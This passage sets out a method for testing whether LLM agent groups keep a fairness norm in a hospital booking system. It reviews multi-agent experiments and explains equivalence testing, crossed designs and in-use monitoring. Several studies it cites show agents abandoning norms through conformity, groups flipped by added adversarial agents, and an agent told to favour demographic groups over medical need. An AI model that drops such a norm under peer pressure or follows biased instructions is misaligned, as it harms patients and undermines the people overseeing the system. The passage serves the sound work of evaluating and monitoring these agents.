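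A deeper objection is that facts about what people do can't settle what agents should do. If most receptionists in a city quietly favour their friends, it doesn't follow that an agent should. Agreement with people can also mean several things, as the evidence on games shows. In dictator games, people usually give away much less than half, yet the British participants rated an equal split as the most appropriate, so an agent can't match both what people do and what they approve of. People also judge the same split differently when an LLM makes it. A survey can measure what people do, what they approve of in a person and what they approve of in an agent, but someone still has to decide which of these the agents should follow, and why.

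## Changing the group in which the agents interact

Even if the hospital settles on a standard and each of its agents meets it when tested alone, the agents may depart from it when they work together, because each will respond to what the others do. They met only copies of themselves in the developer's game, but at the hospital they may also have to deal with another supplier's agents, patients' own AI assistants and the staff.

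### How agents settle on a name

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had groups of agents play a naming game. Two agents drawn at random each picked a letter from a list without seeing the other's choice. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. The agents usually remembered their last five encounters. The prompt didn't mention that they belonged to a group, and there was no reward for agreement across the whole group.

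With each of the four models tested, the groups still settled on a single letter. When there were only two letters, Q and M, a Llama 3.1 agent that had just matched its partner kept its letter 99 per cent of the time, and one that had failed to match switched 97 per cent of the time. A letter with a small early lead therefore produced more matches, and more agents kept it.

With most models, groups agreed on M far more often than on the other letter, even though single agents with no memory picked each about half the time. The experimenters then took groups that had agreed on one letter and added "committed" agents that always used the other, to see how many it took to overturn the agreement.

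| Model | Single agents that picked M | Groups that settled on M | Committed agents needed to overturn M | Committed agents needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama 3** | 49% | 40 of 40 | 6 (group of 48) | 1 (group of 48) |
| **Llama 3.1** | 51% | 40 of 40 | 10 (group of 24) | 0 (group of 24) |
| **Claude 3.5 Sonnet** | 50% | 26 of 40 | 5 (group of 24) | 5 (group of 24) |
| **Llama 2** | 50% | 36 of 40 | 16 (group of 24) | 11 (group of 24) |

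Claude's result could be due to chance, which would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in twelve, but the Llama results could not. The Llama agents' bias came from how they reacted to their memories. A Llama 3.1 agent that had played M against Q, and then Q against M, chose M next in 85 per cent of cases. With the letters swapped, it chose Q in only 45 per cent. Testing agents with empty memories would not have revealed this bias.

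In similar experiments with people, a committed minority of about 25 per cent was enough to change a convention. For the agents, the figure ranged from zero to 67 per cent, depending on the model and the letter. Llama 3.1 groups abandoned Q without any outside pressure. A tester therefore can't apply a threshold measured for one model or convention to another.

Group size can also change which norm emerges. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) measured how four models chose between two words after every possible history of interactions, and used the results to simulate groups of many sizes. Single Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but the preference reversed in groups of six or more. When the choice was between "her" and "his", single agents of all four models had nearly the same tendencies, yet Qwen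 and Phi groups settled on "her" while GPT-4o and Llama groups settled on "his".

Larger groups were more predictable. When groups of GPT-4o agents had to choose between "White" and "African", the share of groups that settled on "African" rose from 63 per cent at the smallest size shown to 100 per cent at the largest. A tester who runs only small groups might expect mixed results from large groups too, although the large groups would choose "African" every time.

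### Why a shared name is weaker evidence than a fairness norm

In the naming game, each agent does best by matching the others, so the result is a convention in Bicchieri's sense. A fairness norm, however, sometimes requires an agent to accept less than it could get. Agents that quickly agree on the name M might still stop treating patients equally as soon as they gain from unequal treatment.

The agents' training text may also describe such games. In *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, Barrie and Törnberg (2025) showed the rules to 14 models. Most identified a coordination game and the strategy of repeating a successful choice. On this view, the agents may only be reproducing human behaviour described in their training text. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) answers that the strength and direction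 of the collective bias vary between models. Both points seem right to me, because published research could explain why the agents agree but is unlikely to explain why Llama groups prefer M.

### The same rule in two groups

A fairness norm can also collapse if too few agents follow it, because each agent's behavior depends on what the others do. In an invented example, ten agents each book appointments for one department. The rule is to leave early slots for the sickest patients, even those of other departments. The developer's agents all follow it in the first week. After that, each follows it only if at least seven of the other nine agents did so the week before. Another supplier's agents always take the early slots for their own departments. If they replace two of the developer's agents, the remaining eight keep following the rule. If they replace three, the remaining seven all stop in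 the second week, because each had only six others following the rule in the first.

If two of the ten agents come from the other supplier, each of the developer's eight agents sees seven others following the rule, so all eight continue. If three come from the other supplier, each of the developer's seven agents sees only six, and all seven stop in the second week. Replacing one more agent lowers compliance from 80 per cent to zero, although the developer's agents have not changed.

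The hospital can't restore the rule by replacing the three outsiders with new agents from the developer. The new agents start by following the rule, but they soon stop too, because no agent sees more than three others following it.

Language models usually react less abruptly. For *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) told agents which of two opinions the others in their group held and asked which one they supported. Across nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, one formula fitted almost all the answers:

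P(m) = ½ {1 + tanh[β(m + h)]}

P is the chance that an agent supports the first opinion, and m is the share of the group that supports it minus the share that supports the second. β measures how strongly agents follow the majority, and h measures their own preference. The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1.

The formula can also describe agents deciding whether to follow the booking rule. The table shows the share of the developer's agents that follow the rule when 10 or 20 per cent of the whole group never follows it. It uses the illustrative values β = 2 and h = 0 and assumes a group large enough for random variation to average out.

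| Week | 10% never follow the rule | 20% never follow the rule |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | 100% | 100% |
| **2** | 96% | 92% |
| **4** | 94% | 82% |
| **6** | 94% | 73% |
| **8** | 94% | 56% |
| **10** | 94% | 19% |
| **12** | 94% | 3% |

A test that ended after four weeks would find 82 per cent compliance in the second group and might well pass it.

De Marzo and colleagues also found that temporarily adding agents to a group can change its opinion lastingly. They added 35 agents with a fixed opinion to a group of 50 Gemma agents. The group switched from supporting gender self-identification to supporting classification by biological sex, and kept its new opinion after the 35 had left. On renewable energy, even 225 such agents had only a temporary effect. In their abstract, the researchers warn of "small numbers of adversarial agents", but 35 is a large number relative to a group of 50. They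 also use "misalignment" to mean only that a group departs from the opinion it would normally reach, which may not be the right one.

Their results do make single-agent tests more useful. The formula, fitted to individual answers, correctly predicted which groups would stay stuck on an opinion they didn't normally favour. The hospital could likewise give one agent made-up records in which 0, 10, 20 and so on up to 100 per cent of the other agents follow the rule. It could then use the agent's answers to forecast how the group would behave, and check the forecast with a few real groups.

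### Sharing a resource

An agent loses nothing by holding an opinion, but it can gain by overusing a shared resource. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025) had agents harvest fish from a lake. In each round, the agents chose how hard to fish, could give up some of their payoff to punish another agent, saw how some of the others had done, and voted on a common rule. Nobody told them the formula that linked their choices to their payoffs. A run lasted up to 50 rounds but ended early if the fish ran out or an agent starved.

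When the fish grew back quickly, DeepSeek-R1 groups often lasted close to the full 50 rounds. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o groups lasted about 30, whether their initial instructions were selfish or altruistic. When the fish grew back slowly, groups of these three models tended to last longer with altruistic instructions, while groups of smaller models failed early with either kind. Some altruistic groups starved because they caught too little, so how long a group survives does not measure how generous its agents are.

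The experimenters then removed parts of the system. Groups that could neither see others' results nor vote lasted 16 rounds on average, compared with 21 across all conditions. With voting alone, GPT-4o groups lasted 17 rounds and groups of the two other models tested lasted 32. So a channel that keeps one model's agents cooperating may not work for another's. If the hospital adds a screen where agents can compare their departments' waiting times, it should test the agents again, because they may start copying whichever department does best, even one that takes other patients' slots.

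### Passing norms on to new agents

A group's membership also changes over time. *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) reports an early experiment on this. Twelve agents played a game in which a donor decides how much to give a recipient, who receives double the amount. Donors could see how recipients had treated others. No pair met twice, so donors could benefit from generosity only through their reputation. The experiment ran for ten generations of 12 rounds each. Between generations, the six richest agents stayed, and six new ones read the survivors' strategies before writing their own.

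Claude 3.5 Sonnet groups became more cooperative and developed increasingly elaborate ways to punish free-riders. Gemini 1.5 Flash groups changed little, and GPT-4o groups grew more distrustful. Groups using the same model also diverged, partly because they started with different strategies. These models are too old for their ranking to matter now, but the variation among groups using the same model is a reason not to rely on a single group.

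It is unclear how much of the change came from some strategies succeeding over others, because new agents might have drifted in the same direction whichever strategies they read. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) points out this weakness and shows how to address it. In the experiment, groups of 20 Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents, each with its own system prompt, solved arithmetic problems for 25 rounds. Agents paid a fine for wrong answers in one market and a fee for each token (a short piece of text) they wrote in the other. When an agent went bankrupt, a reworded copy of a successful agent's prompt replaced its own. In a control condition, the experimenters replaced agents at random.

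Accuracy rose from 37 to 94 per cent in the market where wrong answers cost money, and from 38 to 67 per cent in the control condition. The control's rise could be due to chance, but without the control, a tester would have attributed all of the first market's improvement to selection.

When agents paid per token, accuracy fell from 37 to 10 per cent because short answers were cheaper and more often wrong, even though nobody had rewarded wrong answers. A hospital that keeps replacing its prompts with the cheapest ones could lose a norm in the same way, for example if the cheaper agents skip the page that shows how urgent a case is.

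### Negotiating over patients

*Beyond Arrow's Impossibility* (Chaki, Gourru and Velcin, 2026) reports the experiment closest to the hospital's problem. Two agents negotiated over scarce hospital resources, such as intensive care beds, medicines and nursing hours, in 50 cases of eight patients each. Over three rounds, the agents proposed allocations and criticised each other's. One agent followed an ethical principle and could consult documents about it. The other had either no such principle or instructions to favour some demographic groups over medical need.

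The proposals were scored on six measures, including total expected benefit and inequality between patients. The table shows one of these, the average share of the worst-off patient's needs that each agent's final proposal met.

| First agent's principle | First agent, with neutral partner | Neutral partner | First agent, with biased partner | Biased partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Greatest total benefit** (utilitarian) | 50% | 42% | 46% | 23% |
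| **Equality** (egalitarian) | 67% | 57% | 62% | 28% |
| **Help for the worst-off** (Rawlsian) | 67% | 37% | 59% | 6% |
| **Extra weight for the disadvantaged** (prioritarian) | 74% | 66% | 71% | 50% |
| **Care for the vulnerable** (care ethics) | 70% | 53% | 62% | 19% |

In every row, the first agent's own proposal was 3 to 9 percentage points worse for the worst-off patient when its partner was biased. The first agent seems to have influenced the biased agent too, since the biased agent's score ranged from 6 to 50 per cent depending on the principle the first agent followed. The names of the principles were a poor guide to the results, because the agent told to help the worst-off did less for them than the one told to give extra weight to the disadvantaged.

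Chaki and colleagues conclude that fairness emerges from negotiation, and that a joint allocation can be fairer than either agent's own. These scores can't establish that, because they rate each agent's final proposal separately, and the proposals were often far apart. If one agent's proposal would meet 59 per cent of the worst-off patient's needs and the other's 6 per cent, the outcome depends on which proposal the hospital carries out. The measure is also crude, since it counts a need as met if the patient receives any amount, even one hour of nursing.

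To test whether negotiation makes allocations fairer, the hospital should have each of the two agents propose an allocation alone, then have them negotiate a single binding one, and score all three for fairness. It also has to decide in advance what happens if the agents don't agree.

### Testing the group

The hospital should start with the group it expects to run and change four things about it:

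- **Size.** Test the planned number of agents as well as smaller and larger groups.
- **Share of each model.** Replace a quarter, half and then all of the developer's agents with another supplier's. Most of the groups in the experiments above used a single model, so they provide little evidence about mixtures.
- **Agents that break the norm.** Add them in steps until the norm collapses, then remove them in steps to see whether it recovers.
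- **People.** Let real staff and volunteer patients take part in some runs.

People may also break the norm. In the trust game, Americans exploited AI agents more often than Japanese participants did. If patients or staff exploit the agents more often in one country than in another, a norm close to its tipping point could survive in one country's hospital and collapse in the other's, even with identical agents and prompts.

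On an open platform, a tester can't list who will take part, so they can only try a range of plausible groups and report which ones the norm failed in. De Marzo and colleagues mention Moltbook, a website where AI agents interact and have formed networks with statistical patterns typical of human ones. These patterns don't show whether the agents follow any norm, because they would look the same if agents merely replied to popular posts.

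Agents in the same group influence one another, so each run of a group counts as one observation, however many agents it contains. Pilgrim and colleagues analyse their data this way. The results should also show how the groups differ, since an average compliance of 50 per cent could mean that half the agents in every group follow the rule, or that every agent follows it in half the groups and none do in the rest. The hospital will run only one group, so it needs to know how likely that group is to lose the norm. Even if the norm survives in 20 runs out of 20, the risk of collapse could be as high as about 14 per cent.

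## Running the combined test and judging the result

The hospital's system will combine a new application, Spanish prompts and perhaps a second supplier's model. Testing each change separately isn't enough, because a norm that holds under each one alone can still fail when two are combined.

The prisoner's dilemma experiment by Han and colleagues contains such a case among its 250 combinations of model, penalty size and language. The table shows how often GPT-5.4 Nano cooperated in four of those combinations.

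| | French prompt | English prompt |
|---|---|---|
| **Largest penalty 2.5** | 78% | 85% |
| **Largest penalty 0.1** | 75% | 45% |

Suppose a tester starts with the French prompt and the larger penalties. Shrinking the penalties lowers cooperation by 3 percentage points, and switching to English raises it by 7, so she might expect about 82 per cent after both changes. The actual rate was 45 per cent, a drop she would have missed if she had changed only one thing at a time. Any search through 250 averages will find some striking ones, so this example doesn't show how common the problem is. The two prompts may also differ in more than language.

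### A crossed design

In a crossed design, the tester runs every combination of the changes. The hospital could cross two applications (the money game and the booking task), two languages, two models and two levels of need (equal and unequal), which makes 16 combinations. Wording can't be crossed in the same way, because a Spanish booking prompt can't share its wording with an English game prompt. Each pairing of application and language instead gets its own three independently written prompts, making 48 conditions. Using a Los Angeles and a Lima version of each booking prompt, to separate language from society, brings the total to 72.

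A hospital that can't test all eight combinations of application, language and model should at least test five: the source setting, each change alone, and all three changes together. It would learn whether the full combination fails, but not which pair of changes is responsible. Deck and colleagues changed the language and the model in separate runs, so their results can't show what groups of Chinese models would choose in Spanish.

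### Which term answers which claim

An equation can summarise the four rates for GPT-5.4 Nano:

**rate = 78 + 7E − 3S − 37ES**

E is 1 for the English prompt and 0 for the French one, and S is 1 for the small penalties and 0 for the larger ones. The 7 and the −3 are the effects of making each change alone, and the −37 is the interaction, the extra effect of making both changes together.

Statistical software may instead report the effect of language averaged over the penalty sizes. *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials* explains that in medical trials testing two treatments at once, researchers usually estimate each treatment's effect by averaging over the levels of the other. Switching to English raised cooperation by 7 points with the larger penalties and lowered it by 30 with the small ones, so the average effect is a fall of about 12 points, which doesn't describe what happened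 in either case.

To test claims about need, the hospital has to add a third variable. Suppose the tester picks one of the two parties in advance, always the needier one if their needs differ, and records how often the agents favour that party. For one model, the equation is:

**rate = b₀ + b₁A + b₂L + b₃N + b₁₂AL + b₁₃AN + b₂₃LN + b₁₂₃ALN**

A is 1 for bookings and 0 for the money game, L is 1 for Spanish and 0 for English, and N is 1 when needs differ and 0 when they are equal. The three kinds of claim then depend on different terms:

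| Claim | What the tester checks |
|---|---|
| **Level:** the agents put the sicker patient first about as often in Spanish bookings as in English ones | b₂ + b₁₂ + b₂₃ + b₁₂₃ is close to zero |
| **Response, size:** greater need changes behaviour as much in Spanish bookings as in the English game | b₁₃ + b₂₃ + b₁₂₃ is close to zero |
| **Response, direction:** greater need moves the agents the same way in both | b₃ and b₃ + b₁₃ + b₂₃ + b₁₂₃ have the same sign |
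| **Ordering:** the agents' most common choice stays the same | No single term. She compares the most common choice with the runner-up in each combination |

Statisticians often fit such equations to log-odds instead of percentages, because a percentage can't fall below 0 or rise above 100. An interaction can appear on one scale and not on the other. A rise from 50 to 60 per cent is 10 percentage points and a rise from 90 to 93 per cent is only 3, but the two are nearly equal in log-odds. The hospital should probably state its claims in percentage points, which translate directly into numbers of patients, and it should choose the scale before the test.

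### Averages that hide what models do

A tester with several models may be tempted to average them. Han and colleagues calculated how much of the variation among their 250 averages went with each part of the design:

| Source of variation | Share |
|---|---|
| **Model** | 45.4% |
| **Model and penalty size together** | 17.9% |
| **Model and language together** | 17.0% |
| **Penalty size** | 5.8% |
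| **Language and penalty size together** | 3.6% |
| **Language** | 1.5% |
| **Remainder** | 8.7% |

The choice of prompt language matters, although language alone accounts for only 1.5 per cent. The interaction between language and model accounts for 17 per cent, because a language that raises cooperation in one model may lower it in another. Penalty size accounts for 5.8 per cent, mostly because of Grok. Without Grok, that figure falls to 0.9 per cent, which could be due to chance, although each of the other four models still reacts to the penalties.

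In six of the ten pairs of models, cooperation tended to fall in one model at the scales where it rose in the other. The average over models wouldn't describe any individual model, even if running more games made that average more precise.

An average over personas can mislead in the same way. Qwen cooperated in 44 per cent of its decisions overall, but in 7 per cent when given a cooperative persona and 80 per cent when given a selfish one. Deck and colleagues' main run mixed three versions of Gemini 2.5 and three temperature settings, so its 88 per cent is also an average. A hospital that ran only one of those versions might see a different rate. The tester should fit the equation to each model separately and say that a norm carries over "for these models" only if it does for every one.

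### What counts as one observation

A ten-round game between two agents produces 20 decisions, but they aren't independent, because the agents react to each other and many repeat the same choice. In 60 per cent of cases, a Qwen agent made the same choice in all ten rounds, so the later rounds added little information. Han and colleagues therefore counted each game as one observation, which gave them 10,000 observations instead of 200,000.

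A standard formula shows how much the difference matters. If each game has *m* decisions and the correlation between decisions in the same game is ρ, then:

**effective number of decisions = total number ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)**

With 100 games of 20 decisions each and a correlation of 0.5 between decisions in the same game, the 2,000 decisions provide only as much information as about 190 independent ones. At a cooperation rate of 50 per cent, the margin of error is about 7 percentage points, but a tester who treated all the decisions as independent would report about 2.

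The simplest remedy is to calculate one number per game, or per group if the agents decide together. A tester who wants to keep the individual decisions can use clustered standard errors, which allow for decisions within a game being similar. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, includes them. Another option is a mixed-effects model, which gives each game its own random shift up or down. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) cautions that a model with a single variance for these shifts is only an approximation if some clusters are more uniform than others. That is likely with agents, because Qwen usually made the same choice throughout a game and Claude rarely did. The paper recommends comparing the mixed-effects results with those from clustered standard errors.

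For claims about a language, the number of prompts matters as well as the number of games. *New Report*, a summary of 2026 guidance on statistics for AI evaluation from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), similarly separates accuracy on a benchmark's questions from accuracy on the wider set of similar questions. Suppose three Spanish prompts lead the agents to put the sicker patient first in 50, 78 and 86 per cent of cases. Even if the tester ran each prompt a million times, her 90 per cent interval for Spanish prompts in general would extend about 32 points either side of the 71 per cent average, so she would need more prompts to narrow it.

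The same guidance recommends mixed models because they separate variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. The language models NIST tested scored about 83 per cent on average on two sets of reasoning tasks. On one set, they were more consistent when they answered the same question again, but their results varied more between questions. The hospital should also check how results vary between kinds of patient, because agents that follow the rule in 83 per cent of runs might break it occasionally with every kind or almost always with one.

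### Testing whether two rates are close enough

Most significance tests check whether chance could explain a difference. If it could, there may still be a real difference that the study was too small to detect, but researchers often conclude that there is none. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) found the words "no effect" in 108 articles in one psychology journal, almost all of which based that conclusion on a non-significant result.

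An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The tester sets a margin Δ in advance and assumes that the true difference is at least that large until the data rule it out. The usual procedure consists of two one-sided tests. If *d* is the observed difference and SE its standard error, both of these must hold at the 5 per cent level:

- (*d* + Δ) ÷ SE is above 1.645, which rules out a difference of −Δ or lower.
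- (*d* − Δ) ÷ SE is below −1.645, which rules out a difference of Δ or higher.

This is the same as checking that the 90 per cent interval for the difference lies entirely between −Δ and Δ.

The veil-of-ignorance experiment provides a worked example. Of 34 groups in each language, 30 chose the guaranteed minimum in English, 27 in Mandarin and 17 in Spanish. For English and Mandarin, the difference is 88.2 − 79.4 = 8.8 points, and its standard error is:

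√(0.882 × 0.118 ÷ 34 + 0.794 × 0.206 ÷ 34) = 0.089, or 8.9 points

With a margin of 10 points, the two results are (8.8 + 10) ÷ 8.9 = 2.1, which passes, and (8.8 − 10) ÷ 8.9 = −0.1, which fails. The data rule out a rate at least 10 points higher in Mandarin, but not one at least 10 points higher in English. The table gives the result for each pair of languages.

| Comparison | Difference | 90% interval | Result with a 10-point margin |
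|---|---|---|---|
| **English minus Mandarin** | 9 points | −6 to +23 | Undetermined |
| **English minus Spanish** | 38 points | +21 to +55 | Different by more than the margin |
| **Mandarin minus Spanish** | 29 points | +11 to +48 | Different, probably by more than the margin |

"Undetermined" means the data show neither a difference nor equivalence. The intervals are approximate because the samples are small and only four English groups failed to choose the principle. This imprecision matters most for Mandarin and Spanish, where the interval ends barely above the margin.

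Two rates can also differ detectably and still count as equivalent. *NOLLI* (2026) compared language models on the same kinds of puzzles in English and Korean, with a margin of 10 points. Four of the 12 models it tested for equivalence did detectably better in one language, but by less than 5 points, so they still passed. Almost any difference becomes detectable in a large enough sample, so the tester has to judge whether it is big enough to matter.

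A claim that one outcome is more common than another also needs a test. In Spanish, 32 groups split 17 to 15 between the guaranteed minimum and deadlock. If the two outcomes were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about 86 per cent of the time.

### How many groups, and how wide a margin

With 34 groups per language, the experiment was too small to show equivalence within 10 points at rates like these. Even if exactly 85 per cent of groups in both English and Mandarin had chosen the principle, the 90 per cent interval would have run from −14 to +14. For rates near *p*, the formula that Lakens gives becomes:

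***n* per language = 2(1.645 + 1.282)² × *p*(1 − *p*) ÷ Δ²**

The 1.645 comes from the 5 per cent error rate, and the 1.282 gives the test an 80 per cent chance of success if the true rates are equal. With *p* = 0.85 and Δ = 0.10, *n* is about 220 groups per language. A margin of 5 points would require about 870. If the true rates differ by 3 points, a 10-point margin requires roughly 320 groups per language instead of 220.

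Deck and colleagues chose their sample size to resemble that of the original experiment with students, and they note that researchers have not agreed on how large studies of AI agents should be. Agents cost little to run, so the tester can use many more groups than would be practical with students. The tester can also reduce the number of runs needed by using the same invented patients in both languages and comparing the results pair by pair, as *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) did with passages of text.

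Claims about responses need more data. *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) describes an equivalence test for the difference between two effects, one measured in a model and one in people. The hospital could use it to compare the effect of need in English with its effect in Spanish. That comparison adds up the variances of four rates instead of two, so for the same margin, each condition needs about twice as many runs, and there are twice as many conditions.

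The margin is harder to choose. Lakens suggests that researchers with no theoretical or practical basis for one should use the smallest effect they have enough data to detect. That may be reasonable in basic research, but it would not suit the hospital, because a smaller study would have a wider margin. *Changes in social norms during the early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic*, which covered 43 countries, found no clear basis for a margin and used a tenth of a standard deviation. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) had a better reason for its margin of 5 points, because the best group of models was 30 to 48 points ahead of the next group. It also reported results for margins of 3 and 7 points.

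Such checks matter because the margin can determine the result. In *Does Summary Evaluation Survive Translation to Other Languages?* (2021), small changes to the margin sometimes greatly changed the share of tests that showed equivalence.

The hospital can base its margin on what happens to patients. If 1,000 Spanish-speaking patients a month compete for a slot with someone less sick, a drop of 10 points means 100 more of them lose it. The staff might well find that unacceptable and ask for a margin of 3 points. They may also accept agents putting the sicker patient first more often in Spanish. The tester then only has to rule out a drop, which for a 10-point margin takes about 160 runs per language instead of 220.

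### What each design can support

The table assumes that the agents passed the test in question. Each claim covers only the models that the tester used.

| Design | Strongest claim |
|---|---|
| **One task, one language, one prompt** | The agents behaved this way in this task with this prompt |
| **The same task with several wordings, answer formats and payoff sizes** | The behaviour doesn't depend on those details |
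| **The same, with changes to what agents learn about others' behaviour and opinions** | The agents follow a social norm in this task |
| **One task in several languages, with several translations and comprehension checks** | The norm holds for prompts in those languages |
| **Several applications in one language** | The norm holds in those applications in that language |
| **Applications, languages and models crossed** | The norm holds in each combination that passed |
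| **The crossed design plus unseen applications, drawn at random from a list** | The norm holds in at least a known share of the applications on the list |
| **The same, with local participants for comparison** | In the tested cases, the agents also match what the sampled people do or want |
| **A field trial** | The norm held in use at this site during the trial |

The precision of the result for unseen applications depends on how many applications are tested, however many runs each one gets. If the agents pass in all of 10 applications drawn at random from the list, they could still fail in as many as 26 per cent of the applications on it.

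Only a field trial includes real patients and staff who react to the agents. NIST (2024) included field testing in its ARIA evaluation programme, which aims to fill gaps that make it hard to generalise AI evaluation results to the real world.

### Faults that look like transfer or its failure

**Memorised games** can make a norm seem to carry over. If the agents recognise a prisoner's dilemma in both English and Spanish, they may give the same textbook response in both. The tester can change the payoffs so that the textbook response no longer follows the norm. If the agents still give that response, they are probably recalling it. The tester should also keep some cases unpublished. In its new testing programme, NIST hides the test data from developers because models trained on test questions get inflated scores, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark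 Performance*.

**Shared wording** has a similar effect. If every prompt contains the sentence "treat all parties fairly", the agents may behave alike everywhere because of that sentence. If so, removing it will change their behaviour in every setting. A fault in only one prompt makes a norm seem to fail, as the contradictory goal in the Arabic and Chinese prompts could have done. Such a fault shows up when independently written prompts in the same language give very different results.

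**Floor and ceiling effects** occur when almost every result is at the bottom or top of the scale. If the agents prioritise a patient with chest pain over one with a mild rash in 99 per cent of English cases and 98 per cent of Spanish ones, the rates are equivalent, but only because the cases were too easy. With a smaller difference in urgency, the rates might be 80 and 55 per cent. *NOLLI* left models with very low scores out of its equivalence test because two rates near zero would pass regardless of the models' abilities. The tester should include cases where she expects rates between about 20 and 80 per cent.

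**Unreadable answers** can create a false difference between languages. In the experiment by Han and colleagues, the program asked again if it couldn't interpret a reply, and after three failures it recorded a defection. They set a limit of 2 per cent on such cases. Suppose the hospital's program can't read 2 per cent of English replies and 12 per cent of Spanish ones, and counts them all as violations. Even if the agents never break the rule, the results will show a 10-point gap. Counting unreadable replies separately would reveal the cause.

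**Selective design choices** can produce either result. If a prompt has a 20 per cent chance of passing by luck, a tester who tries ten of them has an 89 per cent chance that at least one will pass. Deck and colleagues' warning about "translation hacking" applies here. The tester should write down the prompts, models, margin and main comparison in advance, and report every version she ran. If she reports several comparisons, she should correct for all of them, as *evalci* does by default. Anyone who suspects selection can rerun the test with new prompts to see whether the result holds.

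### When to test again

A new version of a model requires a new test, even if its name has barely changed. Han and colleagues found that when no penalty exceeded 1, telling agents to be cooperative raised cooperation by 58 percentage points in Gemini Flash-Lite 3.1 but lowered it by 46 points in version 3.5. With larger penalties, the instruction raised cooperation in both versions. A hospital that had tested only version 3.1, and only with small penalties, would have wrongly expected the instruction to raise cooperation in version 3.5 under the same penalties.

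The model can also change without a new name, because a provider can redirect an undated name to a different build. Four of the six model names in the experiment included a date, but the two Gemini names did not. The hospital should ask for a dated version and a warning before the supplier retires it.

More generally, the hospital should test again after any change in what the agents read, what they can do, or whom they deal with, such as a new system prompt, permission to cancel bookings, or the arrival of another supplier's agents. It can start with the combinations that passed most narrowly and those with the largest interactions, and run the same cases on the old and new versions while both are available. If any of these fail, it should run the full test of all 72 conditions. If they all pass, it should still try a few of the other combinations, since the new version may have new weaknesses.

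### What to monitor in use

Once the system is running, the hospital should track how often the agents put the sicker patient first, separately for each language and clinic. It should also count deadlocks, unreadable replies, cancelled bookings and decisions that staff overrule. A rise in overruled decisions may mean the agents have changed or the staff disagree with the rule.

If the overall rate falls, the hospital can reweight the earlier rates by the new mix of patients to see how much of the fall is due to the change in mix. It can also run a fixed set of hidden test cases every week. If the agents' results on these cases also get worse, the model or the software has probably changed. If only real bookings get worse, the cause is more likely to be something the test cases leave out, such as patients who have learned to exaggerate.

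Weekly checks with a 5 per cent error rate will raise two or three false alarms a year. Clinical trials have the same problem when researchers look at the results before the trial ends. Saaibi Meléndez, Botero-Rodríguez and Rincón Rodríguez (2023), in *Samples in randomized clinical trials with interim analysis*, describe several solutions. Pocock's method uses the same stricter threshold at every look, while the O'Brien–Fleming method is very strict at first and relaxes later. Both require a fixed number of looks, so the hospital could use either one for a year of monthly checks. For the weekly test cases, it could repeat the test after an alarm. If the repeat also has a 5 per cent error rate, it will confirm a false alarm about once in eight years. Meanwhile, staff can approve the bookings themselves so that patients don't have to wait for the second result.
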